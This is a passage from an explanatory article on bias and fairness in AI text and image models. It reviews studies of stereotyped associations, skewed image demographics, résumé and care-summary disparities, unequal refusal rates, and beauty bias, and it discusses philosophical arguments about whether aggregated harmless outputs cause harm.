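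The models' own ratings also suggest that they can recognise stereotypes but produce them anyway. When Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the associations for harm, their average ratings correlated fairly well with the human ones (0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). Every model rated some of its own associations as harmful. The models underrated harm in some areas, including income, education and religion, and slightly overrated it for gender. Developers who use a model to screen for stereotypes could therefore miss more stereotypes about poverty than about women.

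### Pictures of "a person"

The first pattern, missing groups, is easier to see in images. In the audit published in February 2026, Balestri tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four descriptions that most people would treat as interchangeable. Each model generated 400 pictures per description, for a total of 3,200. Every prompt contained the word "photorealistic", and none mentioned gender, ethnicity, age or occupation. Face-analysis software then classified the people pictured. The table shows the share of pictures classified as women.

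| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

GPT Image 1.5 generally favours men and the other model favours women, but both favour women when the prompt uses the word "someone". An auditor who tested only that word would have concluded that both models favour women in general. Across all 3,200 pictures, 61.5% showed women, but this fairly mild imbalance does not reflect the results for either model.

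Language models from the same company can also differ greatly. In the StereoTales stories, about 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

The image models did produce similar results on ethnicity. The software classified 95.9% of the Gemini pictures and 96.9% of the GPT pictures as white. Across all 3,200 pictures, it classified 38 people as Black and six as Asian, all of them generated by GPT Image 1.5. Calling a group under-represented usually requires defending a choice of reference distribution, but six Asian faces in 3,200 is far too few for "a human being" by any reasonable standard, since most people live in Asia.

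The pictures also rarely showed children or old people. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

The software's labels are estimates, and it could classify a face only as a man or a woman. Its racial categories are particularly uncertain. The Gemini pictures had darker skin on average than the GPT ones in a separate measurement of color, yet the software labeled nobody in them as Black. Part of the difference in color may come from blush and warm makeup, which Balestri noticed on many of the women. Labeling errors could shift the smaller numbers, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 0.8% and 86.5% women for the same prompt.

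### Women's résumés

An association can also be too slight to notice, even for someone who reads dozens of outputs. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. They used 16 women's and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age group. They generated 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation (34,560), plus others without assigned names, for a total of nearly 40,000.

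On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupations, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Nobody who asked for a single résumé could have spotted the difference, because a résumé for a woman of 34 is as plausible as one for a man of 36. The lift threshold in StereoTales would probably also miss it, since a shift of 1.6 years is unlikely to double the share of women in any age group.

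When the researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave higher scores to older applicants, and age helped men more than women. The extra benefit for men was 0.04 points per year of age, or just over one point over 30 years. An employer would notice an effect this small only when choosing among nearly equal candidates. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model didn't favour men at every age. A woman who used the model to draft her résumé might be affected more by the missing year of experience than by the scoring difference, if she didn't correct the error.

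### The objection that models mirror reality

Many of these associations exist in the real world. People with low incomes tend to have less education, for example, so a model that made its characters' income and education unrelated would misrepresent society. One view is that what critics call bias is therefore often accuracy, and that anyone who dislikes the pattern should blame society rather than the model.

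The objection is right about many associations, and a high lift alone is not evidence of harm. Raters judged 666 of the 784 combined associations in StereoTales to be benign. No sensible developer would want to remove the link between being old and being retired, for example.

As a general defence, however, the objection depends on facts that are often false. The ages in the résumés don't reflect the American workforce, since Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between working men and women in US census data. Even when a pattern is real, models may exaggerate it. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared 100 pictures per job and model with the people who actually run US hospitals:

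| Share of men | Real hospitals | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 73.2% | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| Chief medical officers | 85.7% | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| Chief nursing officers | 9.4% | 46% | 7% | 38% |

The gender balance in Imagen's images was close to reality for chief executives but not for the other two jobs. DALL-E overrepresented men in all three. Evaluators therefore need to check each model and each job separately.

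Even aiming for accuracy can produce exaggeration. Suppose a model has to guess the gender of 100 hospital chief executives, about 73 of whom are men, with no other information about them. If it guesses "man" every time, it will be right about 73 times, but its outputs will include no women. If it guesses "man" 73 times and "woman" 27 times at random, its proportions will be correct, but only about 61 of its guesses will be right (since 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61).

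StereoTales bears on the objection in another way, because the raters also judged whether each pattern is frequent in real-world data. Of the 50 associations they rated most harmful, they judged 26 realistic and 18 unrealistic, and were undecided about six. They considered it harmful to associate non-binary people with work in the arts and Jewish people with work in finance, but thought only the first association was realistic.

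These answers show that people can regard a pattern as both true and harmful, so evidence that an association is realistic won't satisfy everyone who objects to it. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that stories that keep casting poor characters as uneducated can reinforce contempt for poor people, even though the correlation is real. The result is weakened by the study's instructions, which told participants that the two questions were separate and that a real pattern can still be harmful. Without those instructions, some participants might have judged a pattern harmless because it was realistic.

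The answers don't establish which associations are realistic. The instructions asked participants what they believed the data would show, and someone who holds a stereotype will tend to believe the data would support it. The panel was also 90% white and based entirely in the UK, so its members may have known little about, for example, schooling in Southeast Asia. A "yes" meant only that a participant believed a pattern existed, not that it had a particular strength, so it can't justify a model that doubles a real difference.

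The ratings also do not show that the stories harmed anyone. Participants read only a one-sentence description of each association, not the stories, so they were giving opinions about harm rather than reporting effects on themselves.

How much accuracy matters also depends on what the user asked for. If someone asks what a typical farm worker earns, a model should answer from the statistics, even if they are unwelcome. But if someone asks for a story about a farm worker, the model can choose from many real or imagined lives. A story about a farm worker who reads philosophy is no less accurate than one about a farm worker who can't read, so the statistics are no reason for a model to keep writing the second kind.

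## Unequal quality between groups

A model can portray two groups equally well and still serve one of them worse, as in the earlier case of the woman whose chatbot suggests a lower salary than it would to a man. She could check a wrong date or a broken line of code, but there is no single correct salary to check her figure against. Comparing her figure with a male colleague's wouldn't show whether the chatbot was biased, because either of them might have got a different figure by asking again.

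### Fairness to the user and to the person described

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the chatbot's user. Most earlier research concerned third-person fairness, or fairness towards the people a system assesses, such as loan applicants. The researchers focus on users because people may use chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

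One request can raise both issues. In an example from the study, a user called Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily's application for a job at Harvard. If the chatbot writes a clumsier letter because the user is called Lakisha, it is unfair to her as a user, and Emily suffers too. If it writes a weaker letter because the candidate is called Emily, it is unfair to the person described. An auditor tests for the first problem by changing only the user's name, and for the second by changing only the candidate's.

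Sometimes the user is also the person described. If a woman asks a chatbot to draft her résumé and it lists a year less experience than it would for a man, the chatbot both serves and describes her poorly.

### Changing the user's name

At the time of OpenAI's study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers collected 1.1 million real prompts from late 2023 and early 2024 and had the company's models answer them as if the users had different names. They used 350 names associated with women or men and, in some comparisons, with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

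The researchers then gave another model, GPT-4o, each prompt with two answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without showing which was which. GPT-4o classified whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an earlier version, the researchers had revealed which answer went to whom, and the grader had rated almost any difference as harmful, often doing so again when they swapped the labels.

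A pair of answers can look like a stereotype by chance. One prompt asked for project ideas for "ECE", which the model sometimes took to mean a kind of education and sometimes a kind of engineering. Suppose it chose each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman would get education projects and the man engineering ones, and in another quarter it would be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

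H = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

In this example H is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, as it should be for a model that ignores the name.

For gender, H was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for every model tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when writing stories. The other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. The measure detected larger differences where the researchers expected them. On a selection of tasks, the models' rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

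The rates were generally lower for race than for gender, but the results for race are less certain because the grader's ratings matched human ratings less closely. Their correlation with the average human rating was 0.86 for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names.

GPT-4o also scored GPT-4o mini's answers on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the scores did not differ significantly by gender or race. Style differed slightly. GPT-4o judged the woman's answer to be simpler in language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, but people often disagreed with its judgments about which answer was simpler. The study therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4o mini gave women worse answers because of their names.

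OpenAI has kept the test. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a first-person fairness evaluation is the only entry in the chapter on bias.

### Differences that a name does not capture

A chatbot can infer who is asking from more than a name. People also differ in dialect, spelling, vocabulary and the subjects they ask about. An auditor who changes the name but not the prompt holds all of these constant, so the test can't detect whether a chatbot gives poor answers to people who write non-standard English.

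Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara that found such a gap. Those researchers placed a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the description was of someone with less education or weaker English. Since the questions had correct answers, this is a clearer loss of quality than a difference in tone. But a model told that a user's English is poor might respond differently than it would to a user who makes grammatical mistakes.

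The two studies don't conflict, because a model could ignore first names and still react to signs of education. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of its study, lists further gaps in the evidence. The study covered mainly English, two genders and common US names, and it left out speech, where accent might affect how well a model understands the user. OpenAI reported separately on performance for different speakers in its GPT-4o system card.

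### Summaries of care records

A summary of a care record can be unfair to someone who never uses the model. A social worker asks for the summary, but an older person's care may depend on it.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Meta's Llama 3 rewrote each description with the gender swapped, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an otherwise identical Mr Smith. Rickman excluded descriptions that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs in which the number of words per sentence had changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

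Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. Those by Google's Gemma did, although both versions of each description contained the same facts:

| Uses in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |

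Gemma tended to describe men's problems directly and women's more vaguely. In one pair of descriptions, the man went to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma called men's medical histories "complex" but not women's, and more often said that women were coping "despite" their limitations. Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men and found that they very rarely did, so the main problem was that Gemma left out information about women.

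Sentiment analysis software rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. Because councils allocate care according to need, the more negative descriptions could bring men more help, although in a story they might count as bias against men. An auditor who looked only at sentiment could easily misidentify which group was disadvantaged.

A social worker with the full record open could notice that a summary omitted a serious diagnosis. A serious omission is therefore an instance harm, since the record is part of the output's context. But comparing one summary with its record, even carefully, wouldn't reveal that the model tended to omit such information for women. Most people use a summary to avoid reading the record, so they may miss the omission too.

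Rickman didn't measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The tests also provide little evidence about rare remarks. BART, an older model, used "unwise" to describe women's decisions 12 times and men's five times, a difference that was not statistically significant. But even one such remark could influence how a social worker treats a client.

The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 is a reason to be cautious about broad counts of biased models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. Such a count gives a slight difference in wording the same weight as a missed diagnosis. Rickman's study would count as another confirmation, even though one of its two newer models showed no significant difference.

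### Unequal refusals

Models can also protect some groups better than others. If someone asks for an essay arguing that a nationality doesn't deserve healthcare, the model should refuse, whichever nationality it is.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models refuse consistently. They inserted each of 41 groups into each of 800 harmful requests and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They sorted the replies into refusals, full compliance, and compliance with a disclaimer or another sign of reluctance.

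Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities that drew the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those that drew the fewest. Llama and Gemini refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was other men and women. GPT-4o's refusals did not differ significantly by gender, the only case in the study without a significant difference between groups.

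These differences varied in size. A rough estimate from the published test results puts Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), at about 0.33 between gender and reply type for Llama, and about 0.17 between nationality and reply type for GPT-4o. The target clearly affected the reply, but it was far from the only influence.

The models answered each prompt only once. If a model refuses to mock Mexicans but agrees to mock the French, a second attempt might reverse the result. The totals across 800 requests are much less sensitive to chance.

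An essay that insults the French is an instance harm regardless of how the model handles requests about Mexicans. The unequal refusal rates are also a distributional problem. As with toxicity, a model could close the gap by producing insults about every group. Khorramrouz and Levy instead want safeguards to be based on a request's content and intent, without relying on the group's name.

One could argue that some inequality is justified because propaganda against a persecuted minority is more dangerous than the same text about a secure majority. The study doesn't settle this, since it didn't measure how harmful each reply was. The argument may justify extra caution about borderline requests that concern vulnerable groups, but it doesn't justify writing the essay about the French.

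### Equal proportions can hide unequal quality

*Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) proves that a model can generate each group in the right proportion and still do much worse at generating one of them. A developer who finds that a model generates too few women may therefore correct the proportions and overlook a remaining difference in quality.

They measure quality with a divergence, a number that is 0 when a model's outputs have the same distribution as real examples and grows as the two distributions move apart. Let D be the divergence for all outputs together, D_a the divergence for group a alone, and π_a that group's share of the outputs. If the shares match those in the real data, then:

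D = Σ π_a · D_a

The overall figure is therefore a weighted average, which can hide a large gap between groups. In the paper's toy example, two groups are the same size and the overall divergence is 1. One model has a divergence of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other (½ × 0.02 + ½ × 1.98 = 1). A model with a divergence of 1 for each group would get the same overall score, and both models would generate the groups in equal numbers.

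The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the real data contain every group in equal numbers. For any overall divergence the measure allows, and any gap smaller than that divergence, some model has the right group proportions and exactly that overall divergence, but diverges more for one group than for any other, by at least that gap.

The theorem shows that such models are possible, but not that they are common. Since no divergence is negative, the formula also limits D_a to at most D / π_a. In the toy example the limit is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so 1.98 is close to the worst case. The limit is much looser for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the data could have a divergence 20 times the overall figure, so a good overall score gives the weakest guarantee for the smallest groups.

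To see whether such gaps occur in practice, the researchers had language models write Wikipedia-style biographies and compared them with real ones. They measured precision, the share of generated texts that fall within the range of real texts, and recall, the share of real texts that fall within the range of generated ones. Recall is low when a model's outputs lack variety. The researchers compared generated biographies of men with real biographies of men, and did the same for women, so changing how many of each the model wrote would not by itself close a gap.

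The largest gap in precision was 25.37 percentage points, from a small version of Llama 3.2 that scored 53.06% for men and 78.43% for women. But recall was higher for men, at 87.40% against 72.34%. The women's biographies looked more like real ones but covered less of the variety of real women's lives, so it would be misleading to say simply that the model served men worse. Neither metric measures whether a biography is true. The gaps were smaller in the researchers' tests on pictures of faces, reaching 3.2 points for precision and 7.7 for recall.

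Vérine and colleagues propose a standard called equalized generative treatment. It requires the divergences for any two groups to differ by no more than a chosen amount:

|D_a − D_b| ≤ δ

To move a model towards this standard, they use min-max training, which tries to minimize the largest group divergence. At each step, the training program estimates how badly the model is doing on each group and adjusts the model to do better on the worst one. It chooses that group by averaging recent results, so that one unusual batch of examples doesn't determine the choice.

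| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision before | 53.06% | 78.43% | 25.37 |
| Biographies, precision after | 54.78% | 77.05% | 22.27 |
| Faces, recall before | 91.7% | 87.5% | 4.2 |
| Faces, recall after | 86.6% | 86.4% | 0.2 |

For biographies, the training closed only about an eighth of the gap, and nearly half of that improvement came from lower precision for women.

For one of the face models, the method almost eliminated the gap in recall, but only because recall fell for both groups, and more for men. Precision improved slightly for men. The researchers acknowledge that the method redistributes errors and doesn't make everyone better off. Their standard has the same weakness, since a developer can meet it by making the better-served group's outputs worse. Someone who cares mainly about the people receiving poor outputs should therefore look at each group's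 score as well as the gap.

### What a pattern proves about one case

Even if an audit proves that a chatbot gives women lower salary figures, it may be impossible to show that any particular woman received a low figure because she is a woman.

Courts have faced this problem for a long time. Warren McCleskey, a Black man convicted of killing a white police officer in Georgia, challenged his death sentence with a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After allowing for 39 other factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but still rejected the challenge, five to four. The majority held that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with discriminatory purpose.

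Justice Brennan, who dissented, used the same study to estimate how the victim's race affected defendants like McCleskey. In comparable cases, juries imposed death sentences 34% of the time when the victim was white and 14% when the victim was Black. So a defendant sentenced to death for killing a white person would more likely than not have been spared if the victim had been Black, since about 20 of every 34 such defendants (59%) would have been.

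The general formula, where p₁ is the rate of the bad outcome for the disadvantaged group and p₀ is the rate for the other, is:

Share of bad outcomes due to the difference = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The formula assumes that the cases are otherwise alike and that the difference never prevents a bad outcome. If the difference sometimes does prevent one, the formula gives only a minimum for the share of bad outcomes it causes.

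Suppose a chatbot suggests too low a salary to 30% of women and 20% of otherwise identical men. Then at least one third of the women who get a low figure, (30 − 20) / 30, would have got a better one under a man's name. If 10,000 women ask, that is at least 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 who get a low figure. Nobody can tell which women these are, and from these rates alone, none of the 3,000 can show that her name was probably the reason.

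A difference between groups can be stronger evidence about an individual when the groups' results overlap less. If the chatbot always suggested £50,000 to women and £53,000 to equally qualified men, every woman would know she had lost £3,000. Most of the differences in this section are far smaller than the variation within each group, so they are weak evidence about any one person.

An auditor can give a chatbot the same prompt thousands of times under each name, whereas the lawyers in McCleskey's case couldn't hold the trial again with a different victim. Those runs are enough to estimate both rates accurately, though detecting rare differences takes very large samples. But more runs can't show what one woman would have been told under a different name on the day she asked, because her answer was partly a matter of chance.

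### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main categories that treat statistical patterns differently. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the claimant generally has to prove intent. Statistics can support such a claim but often don't settle it. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, and the case rests mainly on the pattern.

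A counterfactual pair resembles evidence of disparate treatment because only the cue to group membership changes. But a model has no intentions in the legal sense, so a court would have to ask what the people who built or used it knew and intended. A model that answers less accurately when people write in a dialect, without using any information about their race, is closer to a case of disparate impact.

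The US government has recently weakened its support for disparate impact liability. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in employment cases in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and that December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations it funds. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers themselves can still sue employers for disparate impact.

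These laws mostly govern decisions by institutions such as employers, landlords and lenders. An employer that used a skewed model to set pay could face a claim. A woman who asked a chatbot for salary advice and then requested too little might have no claim against anyone, because her employer would only have agreed to the figure she named.

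## Whether a pattern of acceptable outputs harms anyone

A woman who gets worse salary advice because of her name has lost something, even if only an audit could reveal it. When a model draws nearly every doctor as a man, it is harder to say who has lost anything. A sceptic could argue that nobody has:

1. No single picture of a male doctor wrongs or harms anyone.
2. A collection of harmless things is itself harmless.
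3. So the pictures together harm nobody, and the skew is only a statistic.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Critics of AI bias usually grant that each picture is harmless, so they need to show that harmless things can add up to a harm. Harmless acts often don't add up to one. For example, if each of a thousand customers pays for their coffee, the group as a whole hasn't stolen from the café.

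### The harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described the best-known counterexample in *Reasons and Persons*. Each of a thousand torturers gives a different victim a very painful electric shock. They then change their method, and each torturer turns a dial that raises the current for all thousand victims by too little for anyone to notice. Once every torturer has turned the dial, the victims are in as much pain as before.

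Because no torturer has made any victim noticeably worse off, the sceptic would have to say that the torturers together have done no harm, even though the victims are in agony. Parfit's explanation, quoted in the New Statesman, is that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together hurt people. As the writer Julian Sanchez summarises Parfit's view, it isn't enough to ask whether an act causes harm in isolation.

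The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers Parfit's solution contentious, according to the New Statesman, which asks whether turning one victim's dial from 0 to 1,000 is no worse than turning a thousand victims' dials from 0 to 1. Similarly, if an image model slightly changes the beliefs of a million viewers, that may not be as bad as one serious injury, even if the total harm is greater.

Some philosophers instead deny that each turn of the dial makes no difference. Let H(k) be one victim's pain after k turns. The total is the sum of the changes from turn to turn:

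H(1000) − H(0) = Σ [H(k) − H(k − 1)]

If no turn changed the pain, the victim would feel nothing. So at least some turns must make the pain worse. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that each torturer should therefore expect to do some harm. Suppose 1,000 turns add 1,000 units of pain in total. If every turn adds one unit, each torturer does one unit of harm. If only every hundredth turn matters, and adds 100 units, a torturer who doesn't know which turns matter has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 100 units, so the expected harm is still one unit.

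Julia Nefsky, who calls the general difficulty "the Problem of Collective Harm", replies to Kagan that pain may not have such exact values. A victim might be unable to tell any setting from the next and still find the last one agonising, just as removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

Kagan and Parfit reject different premises of the sceptic's argument, which fails if either of them is right. If Kagan is right, a picture of a male doctor may carry a tiny expected harm. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) treats the mistake of ignoring such effects separately from the question of sets of acts. If Parfit is right, each picture may be entirely harmless even though the set is harmful.

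Responsibility is also easier to assign for an image model than for the torturers. One company trains the model and decides to release it, so its pictures are more like a thousand turns of the dial by one torturer. Nobody would excuse that torturer because each turn's effect was imperceptible. Parfit's problem returns when several companies' models, along with films and photographs, shape what people see.

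The harm from a pattern of outputs depends partly on what everyone else is doing. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* is about whether it could be justified to kill someone about to inflict a tiny harm on each of many people, and the answer depends partly on how others are behaving. Similarly, a skewed model may do little harm in a country whose films and textbooks show plenty of female doctors, and more where nearly everything else is skewed too.

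In his thought experiment about the harmless torturers, Parfit could stipulate that the dials cause agony. Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticised him for assuming that causal chains of harm are easy to trace, and recommended probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an act is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. This criticism matters for image models because nobody can stipulate how pictures of doctors affect viewers. The thought experiment shows that individually harmless outputs could do harm together, without showing that any real collection of outputs does.

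### Unequal portrayal as a wrong in itself

A critic might try to answer the sceptic without showing that the pattern has any effects. If a city puts up a hundred statues, all of men, women may object that the city treats them as less important, even if no passer-by thinks differently as a result.

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that a just society recognises all its members as equals, and that stereotyped or demeaning portrayals deny some people that status. They call this misrecognition. Their standard, parity of participation, comes from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser and requires that everyone be able to take part in society as an equal.

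Engelmann and Susser reject accuracy as the main test of a portrayal because many groups have no clear boundaries, group members disagree about what counts as accurate, and even an accurate portrayal can help keep a group's status low. This fits the ratings in StereoTales, where people judged some associations both realistic and harmful. A standard based on status can also explain why some differences in how a model portrays groups matter more than others. It is hardly an injustice if a model writes more negatively about accountants than about bakers, because accountants don't have a low status to reinforce.

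But this standard still depends partly on effects. Engelmann and Susser object to stereotyped portrayals because such portrayals "diminish people's ability to participate in society as equals", and a particular model's portrayals might not have that effect.

Someone who thinks unequal portrayal is wrong regardless of its effects needs a reason that doesn't depend on them, such as that it expresses disrespect. The statues can express the city's attitude because the council chose them and everyone can see them. But a developer may not have chosen its model's skew, and no user sees all the pictures. The charge of disrespect is stronger if the developer learns of the skew from an audit and leaves it in place.

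In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define representational harms as the real-world impacts of a system's behaviour, not the behaviour itself. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what someone does in saying something, such as insulting a colleague, and what the words bring about, such as making the colleague feel unwelcome. On their definition, only research on people can show that a representational harm has occurred.

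### Faces that are too attractive

A picture of a good-looking pharmacist is unobjectionable on its own. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) examines whether image models depict people as more attractive than real people are, whether they do so equally for all races, and whether seeing such faces changes how people judge real job candidates.

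The researchers gave the same prompts to 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Each prompt combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with "male" or "female" and one of eight occupations, and none mentioned looks. With five pictures per combination, this made 1,120 pictures per system. Further prompts that left out one of the details brought the total across all systems to 51,300 faces. They compared these with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs that score how attractive a face is.

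On average, the generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above the photographs on one program, 0.94 on another and 0.43 on the third. If scores follow a bell curve, the average generated face scored higher than nearly nine in ten of the photographs on the first program. About 23% of the generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts for women, outscored the median professional fashion model.

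Software may not measure beauty reliably, so the researchers also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 and 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5. Newer versions of some models seemed closer to photographs in the software's scores, but the human ratings didn't confirm this. Midjourney's lead over the photographs in those ratings grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8.

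Faces from prompts for white people ranked as the most attractive in one model, and faces from prompts for Koreans did in another. But in all three models, Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces ranked in the bottom three places, with Nigerian faces last.

An obvious objection is that the programs themselves might favour white faces. To check, the researchers also measured the gap between white and Black faces in photographs. Each program has its own scale, so the table should be read across:

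| Program | White–Black gap in photographs | White–Black gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

A constant preference for white faces would have produced the same gap in both columns. This comparison can't rule out that the programs respond more strongly to the same lighting or styling on a white face. On SCUT and MEBeauty, most of the gap also remained after the researchers allowed for apparent age, skin lightness and dozens of other features.

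### The hiring experiment

Alvero and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether such faces affect people. They asked 570 American adults to rate applicants for a customer service job, and registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

All participants first rated the same four candidates. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups and gave everyone 20 more profiles. Twelve of these had photographs of real people and were the same for all groups. The faces on the other eight were ordinary photographs for one group, retouched versions of those photographs for another, and AI-generated for the third. The written qualifications on each profile were also the same for all groups. The main question was how participants would judge the twelve real candidates they had in common:

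| Faces on the other eight profiles | Hireability (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) | Advanced to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 5.26 | 5.22 | 77.4% |
| Retouched photographs | 5.26 | 5.23 | 78.2% |
| AI-generated faces | 5.07 | 5.00 | 72.5% |

After adjustment for how harshly participants had judged the first four candidates, those who saw AI faces rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. They advanced about 8.7 of the twelve to an interview, compared with 9.3 in the group that saw ordinary photographs. All three differences were statistically significant, though those for hireability and interviews only narrowly. The retouched photographs made no measurable difference.

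The result directly challenges the sceptic's view. In a real hiring round, candidates could lose interviews because of individually harmless pictures, even if they had never seen the pictures or used an image model.

But the researchers chose eight AI faces that people had rated as very attractive, with an average of 5.75 out of 7, so the experiment did not test a model's ordinary output. Even GPT Image 1.5, the generator with the highest human ratings, averaged 5.16, and several others averaged below 4. Ordinary output might have a smaller effect or none.

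The AI faces also differed from the photographs in racial mix and polish, so attractiveness may not be what caused the effect. The retouched photographs don't settle this, because the retouching improved the faces only slightly. The researchers also did not find that the effect grew as participants saw more AI faces, though one might expect such growth if harm accumulates through exposure.

Finally, the experiment didn't test whether making Black faces less attractive than white ones harms Black candidates in particular. It compared groups of participants who had seen different faces, and the lower ratings were an average over all twelve real candidates.

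### What exposure does to beliefs about jobs

Two earlier studies are closer to the stock example of the male doctor. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied search results, not AI images, in *Online images amplify gender bias*. In 2022 they had 423 American adults each use Google to look up either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with the occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving the same ratings.

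The researchers measured the strength of each association by its distance from 0, whichever gender it favoured. The average strength was 0.06 higher among people who looked up pictures than in either of the other groups. The difference was much larger for some occupations. "Model", for example, averaged −0.32 among people who had read descriptions and −0.62 among those who had looked at pictures.

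Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster they sort words when one key is for men and science and the other is for women and the liberal arts than when the pairings are swapped. The group that had looked at pictures scored 0.11 higher than the control group, and still scored significantly higher three days later. Its immediate lead over the group that had read descriptions was not significant. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and Guilbeault and colleagues describe these results only as suggestive. They didn't report whether the change in the direct ratings lasted.

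In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of financial managers, and 85% of the results were of white men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing some of these pictures. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black.

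Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds, roughly as long as people look at an image when scrolling on a phone. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

Neither experiment compared a skewed set of pictures with a balanced set of the same kind. They used text, unrelated searches or abstract patterns as the comparison, so they can't show how much of the effect a developer would remove by balancing a model's output. The beliefs of Guilbeault's participants did tend to follow the gender balance of the pictures they found. This suggests that balance matters, but people also start with beliefs that resemble what a search engine shows them.

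### When one model's output feeds another

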